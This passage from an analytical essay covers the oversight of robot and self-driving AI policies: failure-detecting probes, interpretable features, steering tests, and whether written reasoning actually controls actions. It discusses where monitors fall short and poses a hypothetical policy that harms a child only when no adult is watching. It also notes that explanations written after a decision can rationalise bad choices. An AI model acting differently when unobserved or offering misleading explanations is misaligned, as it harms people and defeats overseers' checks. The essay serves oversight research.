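Podolinsky and colleagues improved the activation probe instead. They argue that a probe trained on whole failed runs mostly learns what the aftermath of a failure looks like, such as an empty gripper hovering over a plate. They therefore train their probe, VLA-TuG, only on the part of each failed run before the marked failure. It averaged 44.3 over the five simulated settings, compared with 39.6 for SAFE-LSTM. On the benchmark with the most tasks, the two were level when the new tasks were only mildly unfamiliar, but VLA-TuG scored 39.0 to SAFE-LSTM's 30.1 when the tasks required an entirely new skill. On a real robot with an unseen task, the two were almost equal, at 25.8 and 25.1.

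They also replaced ordinary conformal prediction with a method that bounds both kinds of error. The user chooses a maximum rate of false alarms α and a minimum share β of failures to catch in time. The method looks for a threshold that meets both targets with 90% confidence, and returns none if it can't find one. Depending on the targets, it returned none in 4 to 7 of 14 tests. It is useful to learn before deployment that no such threshold was found, since conformal prediction always returns a threshold, even for a poor detector.

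When VLA-TuG returned a threshold, it met both targets in every test on familiar tasks. On unseen tasks, it met the false-alarm target in 40% to 86% of tests and the detection target in 57% to 90%. Ordinary conformal thresholds met their false-alarm target in at most 21% of tests on those tasks. VLA-TuG is clearly better, but neither method gives a guarantee in the usual sense on unseen tasks.

Having both bounds allows Podolinsky and colleagues to say how far to trust an alarm. If a share π of all runs fail, then

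P(failure | alarm) ≥ πβ / (πβ + (1 − π)α).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the detector catches at least 60% of failures in time and flags at most 20% of successes. If half of all runs fail, at least 75% of alarms are correct. If only one run in twenty fails, that minimum drops to about 14%. The monitor that compares a car's path with its stated reason had the same weakness.

### From alarms to explanations

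An alarm based on a single score doesn't show what went wrong. *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?* (2026) examines whether the internal signals behind such a score can be broken down into features a person could interpret. Most attempts at this use sparse autoencoders, which researchers have also applied to image and protein models.

Early results on robots were mixed. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (Ahmed, Nag and colleagues, 2026) reports that Swann and colleagues found interpretable features that could steer a VLA, but most responded only to a narrow set of episodes or scenes. At most one in ten features was general, and on OpenVLA fewer than one in two hundred were. Ahmed and colleagues attribute this to Swann and colleagues averaging the activations for all parts of the image, instruction and action before training the autoencoder.

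They trained theirs on each token separately and listed possible names in advance, such as "bowl grasped" or "gripper closing next". A name counted only if it was accurate at least 90% of the time the feature was active, first in the original episodes and then in new ones. On OpenVLA, features still had valid names for both states and upcoming decisions even on an unseen task, while no individual neurons or random directions qualified for a name.

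A monitor using only these named features detected failures about as well as one using all the activations. On π₀.₅ in simulation, its ROC-AUC was 99.1, compared with 98.8 for the monitor using all the activations. On a real robot, both main monitors performed too close to chance to tell whether they worked, partly because an operator stopped each failing attempt about two seconds after it went wrong. Ahmed and colleagues did not compare their monitor with one that reads actions.

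The features can help explain what went wrong when an alarm is raised. In one failed attempt, the feature for closing the gripper became active, but those for grasping or lifting the bowl never did. A language model turned this record into a short note about the missing grasp. The notes mostly agreed with the feature records, but they matched the simulator's failure type in only 15 of 48 OpenVLA failures, so an overseer relying on them would be misled about the type of failure more often than not. Ahmed and colleagues attribute the errors to gaps in their list of concepts.

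### Does the robot move as the feature's name predicts?

Researchers test whether a policy uses a feature by changing the feature and watching the robot. Ahmed and colleagues held one feature at a high value throughout each simulated run of OpenVLA. For 12 of 14 features named after movements, the arm moved in the named direction in at least 92% of steps, up from at most 25%. Steering the activations along random directions hardly moved the arm.

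On π₀.₅, the same test moved the arm along the named axis but in the wrong direction. Turning up a feature that is normally active before the arm moves in the +x direction cut the share of +x steps from 36% to 6%. The feature is safe to read because its name correctly predicts the movement, but it is dangerous to steer with, at least until someone has checked whether turning it up increases or decreases that movement.

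Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, chose features whose activity changed at key moments of a movement, such as a grasp or a release. On OpenVLA, removing one such feature lowered the success rate from 68.0% to 48.8% on average, while removing a random one made no real difference. π₀.₅ has one part that processes images and language and another that generates actions. Removing a single feature from the first part lowered success by less than 3 percentage points, but removing a top-ranked feature from the second usually reduced it to nearly zero. This shows that the robot depends on that feature, but it doesn't establish what the feature means.

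Smaller changes had more specific effects. Making one feature 1.5 times as strong made the arm lift a bowl 6.1 centimetres higher, and every attempt still succeeded. But that feature came from the random sample, not from the ranking meant to find important features. On a real arm told to approach red or yellow poker chips, weakening selected features left the gripper farther from the right pile. Jin and colleagues do not claim reliable control, and they kept the changes small because large ones could cause dangerous movements.

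A sparse autoencoder also loses information, and the usual measure of that loss can be badly misleading. Jin and colleagues replaced one layer's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction and let the robot continue.

| Policy and layer | Variance reconstructed | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, layer 16 | 99.9% | 68.0% | 0.0% |
| OpenVLA, layer 31 (last) | 99.5% | 68.0% | 34.8% |
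| π₀.₅, image and language part, layer 11 | 96.3% | 96.8% | 97.8% |
| π₀.₅, action part, layer 17 | 95.9% | 96.4% | 97.2% |

OpenVLA assigns each part of a movement to one of 256 fixed values, so a tiny error can select the wrong value, and the errors add up over many steps. Most failed runs ended with the arm almost motionless. π₀.₅ outputs continuous values and tolerates small errors, but *Not All Features Are Created Equal* reports that averaging the model's action tokens before training the autoencoder cut success from 89.9% to 3.3%, even though the reconstruction still captured more than 95% of the variance.

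A monitor that only reads the features doesn't disturb the robot in this way. But if the robot can't work from the reconstruction, the features must be missing something it uses, and an overseer can't tell whether the missing part matters for safety. Jin and colleagues avoided the loss in their steering tests by adding only the intended change to the original activations.

### What kind of evidence would persuade people?

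An alarm can pause a robot arm for a few seconds without persuading anyone, but evidence for withdrawing a model from use has to be persuasive, especially if the company that sells the model disagrees. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argues that only behavioural evidence will persuade people that a system is misaligned, meaning that it pursues aims its developers did not intend. Outsiders can judge a recording of a robot doing something plainly wrong, but they would have to take a probe reading largely on trust. The robot studies give them good reason to doubt it, since a correctly named feature can push the arm the wrong way and a nearly perfect reconstruction can stop it working.

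Defenders of internals reply that a system's artifacts and behaviour can look fine while its internals show a problem. Ordinary failures give this some support. Ahmed and colleagues point out that when a gripper closes too early, a recording can't show whether the policy misjudged the position of the bowl or decided to close before reaching it. Seligmann and colleagues also used activations to catch repeated grasps that looked normal in the commands. If a problem is rare or deliberately hidden, overseers who wait for bad behaviour may not detect it until it causes harm.

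I think the two positions are more compatible than they sound, because people can use findings about internals to choose which behaviour to test. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* recorded π₀.₅'s activations during one task and inserted them while the robot was looking at the scene for another. The arm followed the recorded task's path in 99.6% of 1,968 episodes, which suggests that the activations encode a movement to fixed coordinates more than an idea such as "put the soup in the basket". Few people outside the field would find that alarming, but it implies that the robot should fail if someone moves the basket, which anyone can check. A policy that reliably put soup in a basket put it on the floor when the basket was five centimetres to the left.

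### Failure is not bad intent

All these detectors look for signs that a robot will fail at its task, but a robot with a harmful aim might still succeed at it. Suppose a policy had learned to leave a knife within a child's reach whenever no adult was in view, and otherwise did the washing-up perfectly. Its action chunks could be consistent and of normal size, so detectors that check those properties could miss it. SAFE isn't trained to detect this behavior either, because its training labels record only whether the robot completed the task. Seligmann and colleagues acknowledge that their system can miss even failures that involve no harmful aim, such as when a robot confidently ignores its instruction.

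None of these studies tested for bad intent, nor did the research on cars, images and proteins. The Sokoban experiments came closest, since Bush and colleagues read an agent's plan from its activations before the agent carried it out. But that agent was only trying to solve the puzzle, and the researchers knew which quantities to look for.

A proper test would need a policy trained to cause a specific harm under specific conditions, and a detector built by people who didn't know what the harm was. Reading activations might have an advantage there, because the policy must detect that the conditions are met before it acts on them. A probe would still need training examples, and a sparse autoencoder would need a feature for the right condition and someone who recognised what that feature meant.

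## What do artifacts cost, and will developers keep them?

Overseers can read only the artifacts that developers choose to keep producing. Artifacts take computing time to write and additional time to check, and they can lower performance. *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that written reasoning made its strongest driving model slightly worse. Some developers have responded to these drawbacks by shortening the reasoning, hiding it, or using it only in training.

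### The time budget

A car that makes ten plans a second has 100 milliseconds for each one. XPeng's *XCoT-VLA* (2026) describes a driving model with an even tighter budget of 83.3 milliseconds. XPeng, a Chinese carmaker, estimates the time needed to write M tokens of reasoning as

time = F + 3.25M milliseconds,

where F is the time the model takes to process its input and start writing. XPeng's figures for an H100, a data-centre chip from NVIDIA, imply that F is about 19 to 47 milliseconds, depending on the length of the input. That leaves room for 11 to 19 tokens, or about one short sentence, while XPeng considers 40 to 80 tokens typical for a written rationale. The estimate also leaves out other work, such as preparing the camera images.

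The table collects the main costs. The studies used different hardware and different models, so only figures from the same study are directly comparable.

| Cost | What it covers | Figure | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generating | A robot arm's written reasoning and action, per step (Duan and colleagues) | 5.0 s | RTX 4090 |
| Generating | The same, reusing earlier text | 2.2 s | RTX 4090 |
| Generating | The same, without waiting for new text | 0.69 s | RTX 4090 |
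| Generating | 80 tokens of driving text (*XCoT-VLA*) | 0.28–0.31 s | H100 (estimate) |
| Generating | 6 special driving tokens (*XCoT-VLA*) | 0.04–0.07 s | H100 (estimate) |
| Reading | Rule-based check of a car's path (*Drive the Thoughts*) | 0.002 s | One CPU core |
| Reading | The same path, judged by Jev 1.14 | 0.10 s | Hosted service |
| Reading | The same path, judged by DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 3.75 s | Hosted service |
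| Reading | The same path, judged by Qwen3.5-4B | 30.5 s | A100 |
| Reading | ActProbe's check of an action chunk (Huang and colleagues) | 0.003 s | – |
| Generating and repairing | A car's written reason, per step (Karnik and colleagues) | 2.27 s | H100 |
| Generating and repairing | A robot arm's reasoning, per step (Karnik and colleagues) | 4.40 s | A100 |
| Preparing | Labelled reasoning traces for the car and the arm (Karnik and colleagues) | 49,303 and 47,298 | – |
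| Preparing | Recorded attempts to train ActProbe | 50 per task | – |
| Lost performance | Navigation score of the strongest model, without and with written reasoning (Lin and colleagues) | 73.5 and 72.1 | – |

### Writing the artifact

A robot that needs five seconds of computing for each action spends most of its time standing still. Nearly all of that computing time goes to generating the reasoning text, which often runs to hundreds of tokens, while the action takes about seven. Duan and colleagues noticed that much of the text repeats between steps, with only 8.4% of the written plan changing on average, so their faster versions keep the old text and update it. The model writes all parts of the reasoning and the action at the same time, basing each part on the previous step's text.

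This didn't reduce performance overall. The average success rate in simulation rose from 70.3% to 80.0%, or to 77.5% when the arm also stopped waiting for new text. However, it makes the text harder to use for oversight. The newest reasoning can affect later actions but mostly comes too late for the current one. An overseer who pairs each action with the text written alongside it would check the action against reasoning the model hadn't used, so the log needs to store the version the model received.

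The robot can also make mistakes by acting on outdated text. On tasks where the layout of objects varied, success fell from 83% to 75% when the arm stopped waiting for new text, and Duan and colleagues suspect that the reasoning no longer matched the scene.

Predicted images and other forecasts can take even longer to generate than text. *Reasoning Without Inference Cost* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison in which models that predict future states together with actions took 4.8 to 83 times as long per action chunk as a comparable vision-language-action (VLA) model.

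In image generation, the extra time comes from repeated calls to the image model. If each edit in Chain-of-Image Generation takes as long as generating a picture from scratch, a prompt with eight parts takes at least eight times as long as making the whole picture at once. A person waiting for a picture may accept that delay, but it is too long for a self-driving car in traffic.

### Reading it in time

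Some monitors would be too slow to judge a plan before the car acts on it. Each path in *Drive the Thoughts* covers 6.4 seconds of driving. DeepSeek typically takes 3.75 seconds to judge one, by which time the car would have driven more than half of it, and Qwen finishes long after the path has ended. If the car made ten plans a second, DeepSeek could check about one in 38 and Qwen about one in 305.

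Model size doesn't explain the difference. Qwen3.5-4B is much smaller than DeepSeek's model, but it generated about seven times as many tokens before answering. Jev 1.14 generates no text and returns a probability for each possible score. Its median time of 102 milliseconds almost meets the ten-per-second rate, but one check in twenty took more than 156 milliseconds. None of these times include gathering the lane positions the judge needs. The faster monitors were also less accurate.

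A car may not need to check every plan, because consecutive plans overlap by several seconds. How often it should check is an open question. Slow judges are still useful for reviewing recorded drives, where a 30-second delay hardly matters.

ActProbe is fast because it reads only a few numbers and has about 24,000 parameters. Repairing text takes far more computation. TRUST's value model for driving has about 4 billion parameters, and steering with it added about 81% to the driving model's computing time, which implies that the driving model alone took about 1.3 seconds per step. A simulator can wait that long between plans, but on a real road the whole system would have to run much faster.

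### Preparing a monitor and an artifact

Monitors differ greatly in how much labelling they need. Karnik and colleagues needed nearly 50,000 labelled traces for each of their two value models. ActProbe needs only the final result of each attempt, so preparing it takes little work wherever someone already records successes and failures. The judges in *Drive the Thoughts* needed no training, but the best monitor depended on a detailed road map.

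Developers can train a sparse autoencoder without labels, but they have to train a new one and interpret its features for every new model. They can keep using a program that checks waypoints after they replace the model, as long as the new model outputs its path in the same format.

Preparing the artifact can take more resources than preparing the monitor. XPeng trained its model on about 3.6 million labelled driving samples, 200,000 of them annotated by people. *Revisiting Embodied Chain-of-Thought for Generalizable Robot Manipulation* used 226.3 million automatically labelled samples from robot recordings.

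Automatic labels contain mistakes, and the robot learns those too. In one test, training on automatically labelled gripper positions lowered the robot's success rate by 5.6 percentage points, and training on boxes drawn around objects lowered it by 6.1. These losses are unfortunate for oversight, because both kinds of label are coordinates, which are among the easiest things for a program to check. Hiding the reasoning from the model in some training examples reduced the losses to about one point.

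### Reasoning that only exists in training

The same study found that adding more reasoning data could make a robot perform worse if it had to write its reasoning before each action. Reasoning from one dataset slightly improved performance on most tests, but reasoning from four datasets lowered it on every test, by 1.6 to 3.6 percentage points compared with using none. The researchers think mistakes in the text carry over into the actions that follow.

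The ERVLA model learns from written reasoning but normally acts without writing any. During training, a marker in each example switches the reasoning on or off. On the LIBERO-Plus benchmark, ERVLA succeeded 86.9% of the time, compared with 70.8% for a version trained without the reasoning. In real-world tests, it succeeded in 55% of trials, while an older model that writes its reasoning before acting succeeded in 24%.

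An overseer who can set the marker can still make ERVLA write out its reasoning. But the model writes that text with reasoning switched on, while the robot acts with it switched off. The overseer could check for a mismatch by running both modes on the same images and comparing the actions. If they differ, the text may explain an action the robot won't take.

Li and colleagues go further, and their finished model can't write reasons at all. They divide a task such as straightening a bottle into phases (approach, grip, rotate and withdraw) and have a language model explain each phase. During training, the policy's internal vector for each part of the movement should resemble the explanation of the matching phase. The added penalty for part i is

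0.1 × (1 − cos(g(zᵢ), e)),

where zᵢ is the internal vector, g is a small network that converts it, and e represents the explanation as a list of numbers. The cosine is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction, so the penalty then disappears.

On the bottle task in simulation, this raised success from 79% to 90%. Success was only 71% when the policy received the same explanations as input, and 74% when it was trained to predict their words. The developers discard g before using the robot, so an overseer can see the action chunks but not the reasons for them.

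A developer could keep g and use it to estimate which phase the robot is in, but that would mean reading internals. It also might not work well. The researchers measured how clearly their training had separated the phases inside the model and got 0.047, where 1 means perfectly separate.

### Fewer words, or none

XPeng keeps the reasoning but replaces sentences with two to six tokens from a fixed list. To turn right near a pedestrian, the car might output RIGHT_TURN_PREPARE, DECELERATE and HAZARD_YIELD. Some tokens include the reason for a maneuver, so changing lanes to follow the route has a different token from changing lanes to pass slow traffic.

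These tokens may be better than sentences for an automatic monitor, because a program doesn't have to guess what "move over" means and the tokens always come in the same order. But HAZARD_YIELD doesn't specify whether the hazard is a cyclist or a fallen branch, or where it is. An overseer could check that the car slows down but couldn't tell from the tokens whether it had detected the right hazard.

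The short tokens also did better than sentences in XPeng's tests, with the lowest error on all eight measures of path accuracy. Sentences did better than no reasoning on six of the eight, but they made the sideways error about 7% worse in ordinary driving. Compact tokens that didn't link each manoeuvre to a reason were less accurate than the linked ones, so in this comparison the more meaningful tokens also produced better paths.

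It is less clear whether the car follows the tokens. The part that generates the path also receives the camera data, so it can bypass them. XPeng created the training labels by looking at what a human driver did next and choosing a reason that fit. Each label therefore matches its recorded path, and a model could learn to produce both from the images alone. One test would be to force RED_LIGHT_HOLD at a green light and see whether the car stops, but XPeng doesn't report doing this.

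In *Continuous Reasoning for Vision-Language-Action*, Wu, Matsushima and Ota (2026) replace written reasoning with a set of vectors that the model produces before it acts. They argue that a written step such as "first complete subtask 1" covers many action chunks and so gives little guidance about the next movement. During training, a slowly updated copy of the model must also be able to choose good actions using the same vectors, which they call verification.

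The method raised average subtask success over π₀.₅ by 40.4% on one real robot and 26.3% on another, so developers have an obvious reason to want it. But only another copy of the model can do this kind of verification. The vectors are internals, so an overseer can't read them directly. The researchers also removed some shortcuts that would have let the policy ignore the vectors, so its actions may depend more closely on this hidden reasoning than many driving models' actions depend on the sentences they write.

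### Writing the reason before or after the action

Lin and colleagues, at the carmaker Li Auto, studied whether the order matters. A model that reasons first follows the bypass formula, in which the action a depends on both the observation o and the written reasoning z. A model that decides first instead follows

p(a, z | o) = p(a | o) · p(z | a, o).

Changing the text then can't change the action, because the model has already chosen it.

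One task was to navigate an underground car park by following signs. When the model reasoned before answering, its F1 score was 72.1. Replacing its reasoning with an unrelated passage cut the score to 11.8, and reversing the directions in its reasoning cut it to 16.8, so the text clearly controlled the answer. But the reasoning in this task usually ends by stating the decision, so the model could do well just by copying that decision.

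The effect was much smaller when the model had to draw a path to a target, such as a parked car. The average path error rose from 1.83 metres to 2.00 with the unrelated passage and to 1.88 with the reversed directions. An overseer who tested only which turn the model names would therefore overestimate how much the reasoning controls the car's path.

The next table shows how the strongest model performed with each arrangement.

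| Written reasoning | Navigation score (F1) | Path error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.5 | 1.82 m |
| Before the decision | 72.1 | 1.83 m |
| Before the decision, shorter and more focused | 73.9 | 1.74 m |
| After the decision | 74.5 | 1.80 m |

Reasoning after deciding gave the best navigation score. Training may account for some of that, since the models in the table learned from differently ordered examples. But Lin and colleagues also trained one model on both orders, and it scored 74.0 when it decided first and 71.7 when it reasoned first, so the order itself seems to matter.

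Reasoning first sometimes helps, though. It raised the weakest model's navigation score from 63.7 to 68.9. In a test with a robot arm, it raised success from 62.0% to 67.1%, although reasoning afterwards did better, at 69.2%. Lin and colleagues conclude that capable models should learn from written reasoning without depending on it when they act.

Another option in their table, shorter and more focused reasoning before the decision, gave the lowest path error and came within a point of the best navigation score. They object that such text is expensive to prepare and that a mistake in it can still lead to bad driving decisions. Both objections are reasonable, but the first is about the expense of good labels and doesn't show that readable reasoning has to make a car drive worse.

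Text written after the decision can still be useful if, for example, it mentions a pedestrian whom the planned path ignores, which would be a good reason to stop. But to act on this, the car would have to wait for the text before moving, and would lose the time it had saved by deciding first. The model's decision is also part of its input when it writes the explanation, so it can easily produce a reason that fits a bad decision.

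### Reasons to keep them

The most practical reason to keep written reasoning is that it may help in unusual situations. NVIDIA reported its largest gains on challenging scenes, and Karnik and colleagues' corrections reduced collisions only on the hardest drives. An average over ordinary driving can hide such benefits. A developer could save time by having the car generate written reasoning only when a scene looks difficult. The overseer would then have text for many of the most important moments, provided the car detects that they are difficult.

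Developers also need to find out why their systems fail. In one scene from Karnik and colleagues, Alpamayo 1.5 wrote that a stopped van was blocking its lane, when the van was in the next lane. An engineer who reads this knows to look for errors in how the model assigns vehicles to lanes. But debugging doesn't require the car to write anything while driving, because an engineer can replay the recorded images later with the reasoning switched on. The need to debug may therefore lead developers to keep the model's ability to write reasons, but not to use it on the road.

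The law gives developers a reason to keep records, but not necessarily plans. Article 12 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically. These records must help identify risks and monitor the system, but the article doesn't mention plans or reasoning. Article 13 requires enough transparency for the organisations that use a system to interpret its output. Article 86 gives people significantly affected by certain decisions a right to an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Article 2 leaves AI in road vehicles largely to separate vehicle legislation.

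UN Regulation No. 157, on automated lane keeping, requires cars to record events such as system activation, requests for the driver to take over and the start of an emergency manoeuvre. Its list of events doesn't include the planned path or a written reason for a manoeuvre.

None of these provisions requires an explanation to have influenced the decision it explains. Where a rule requires reasons, a developer might be able to comply with text that the model writes after the decision, which is also the arrangement that scored best on Li Auto's navigation test. Developers are more likely to keep waypoints than written reasons, because a car that follows a planned path has to produce the path even if no one reads it.
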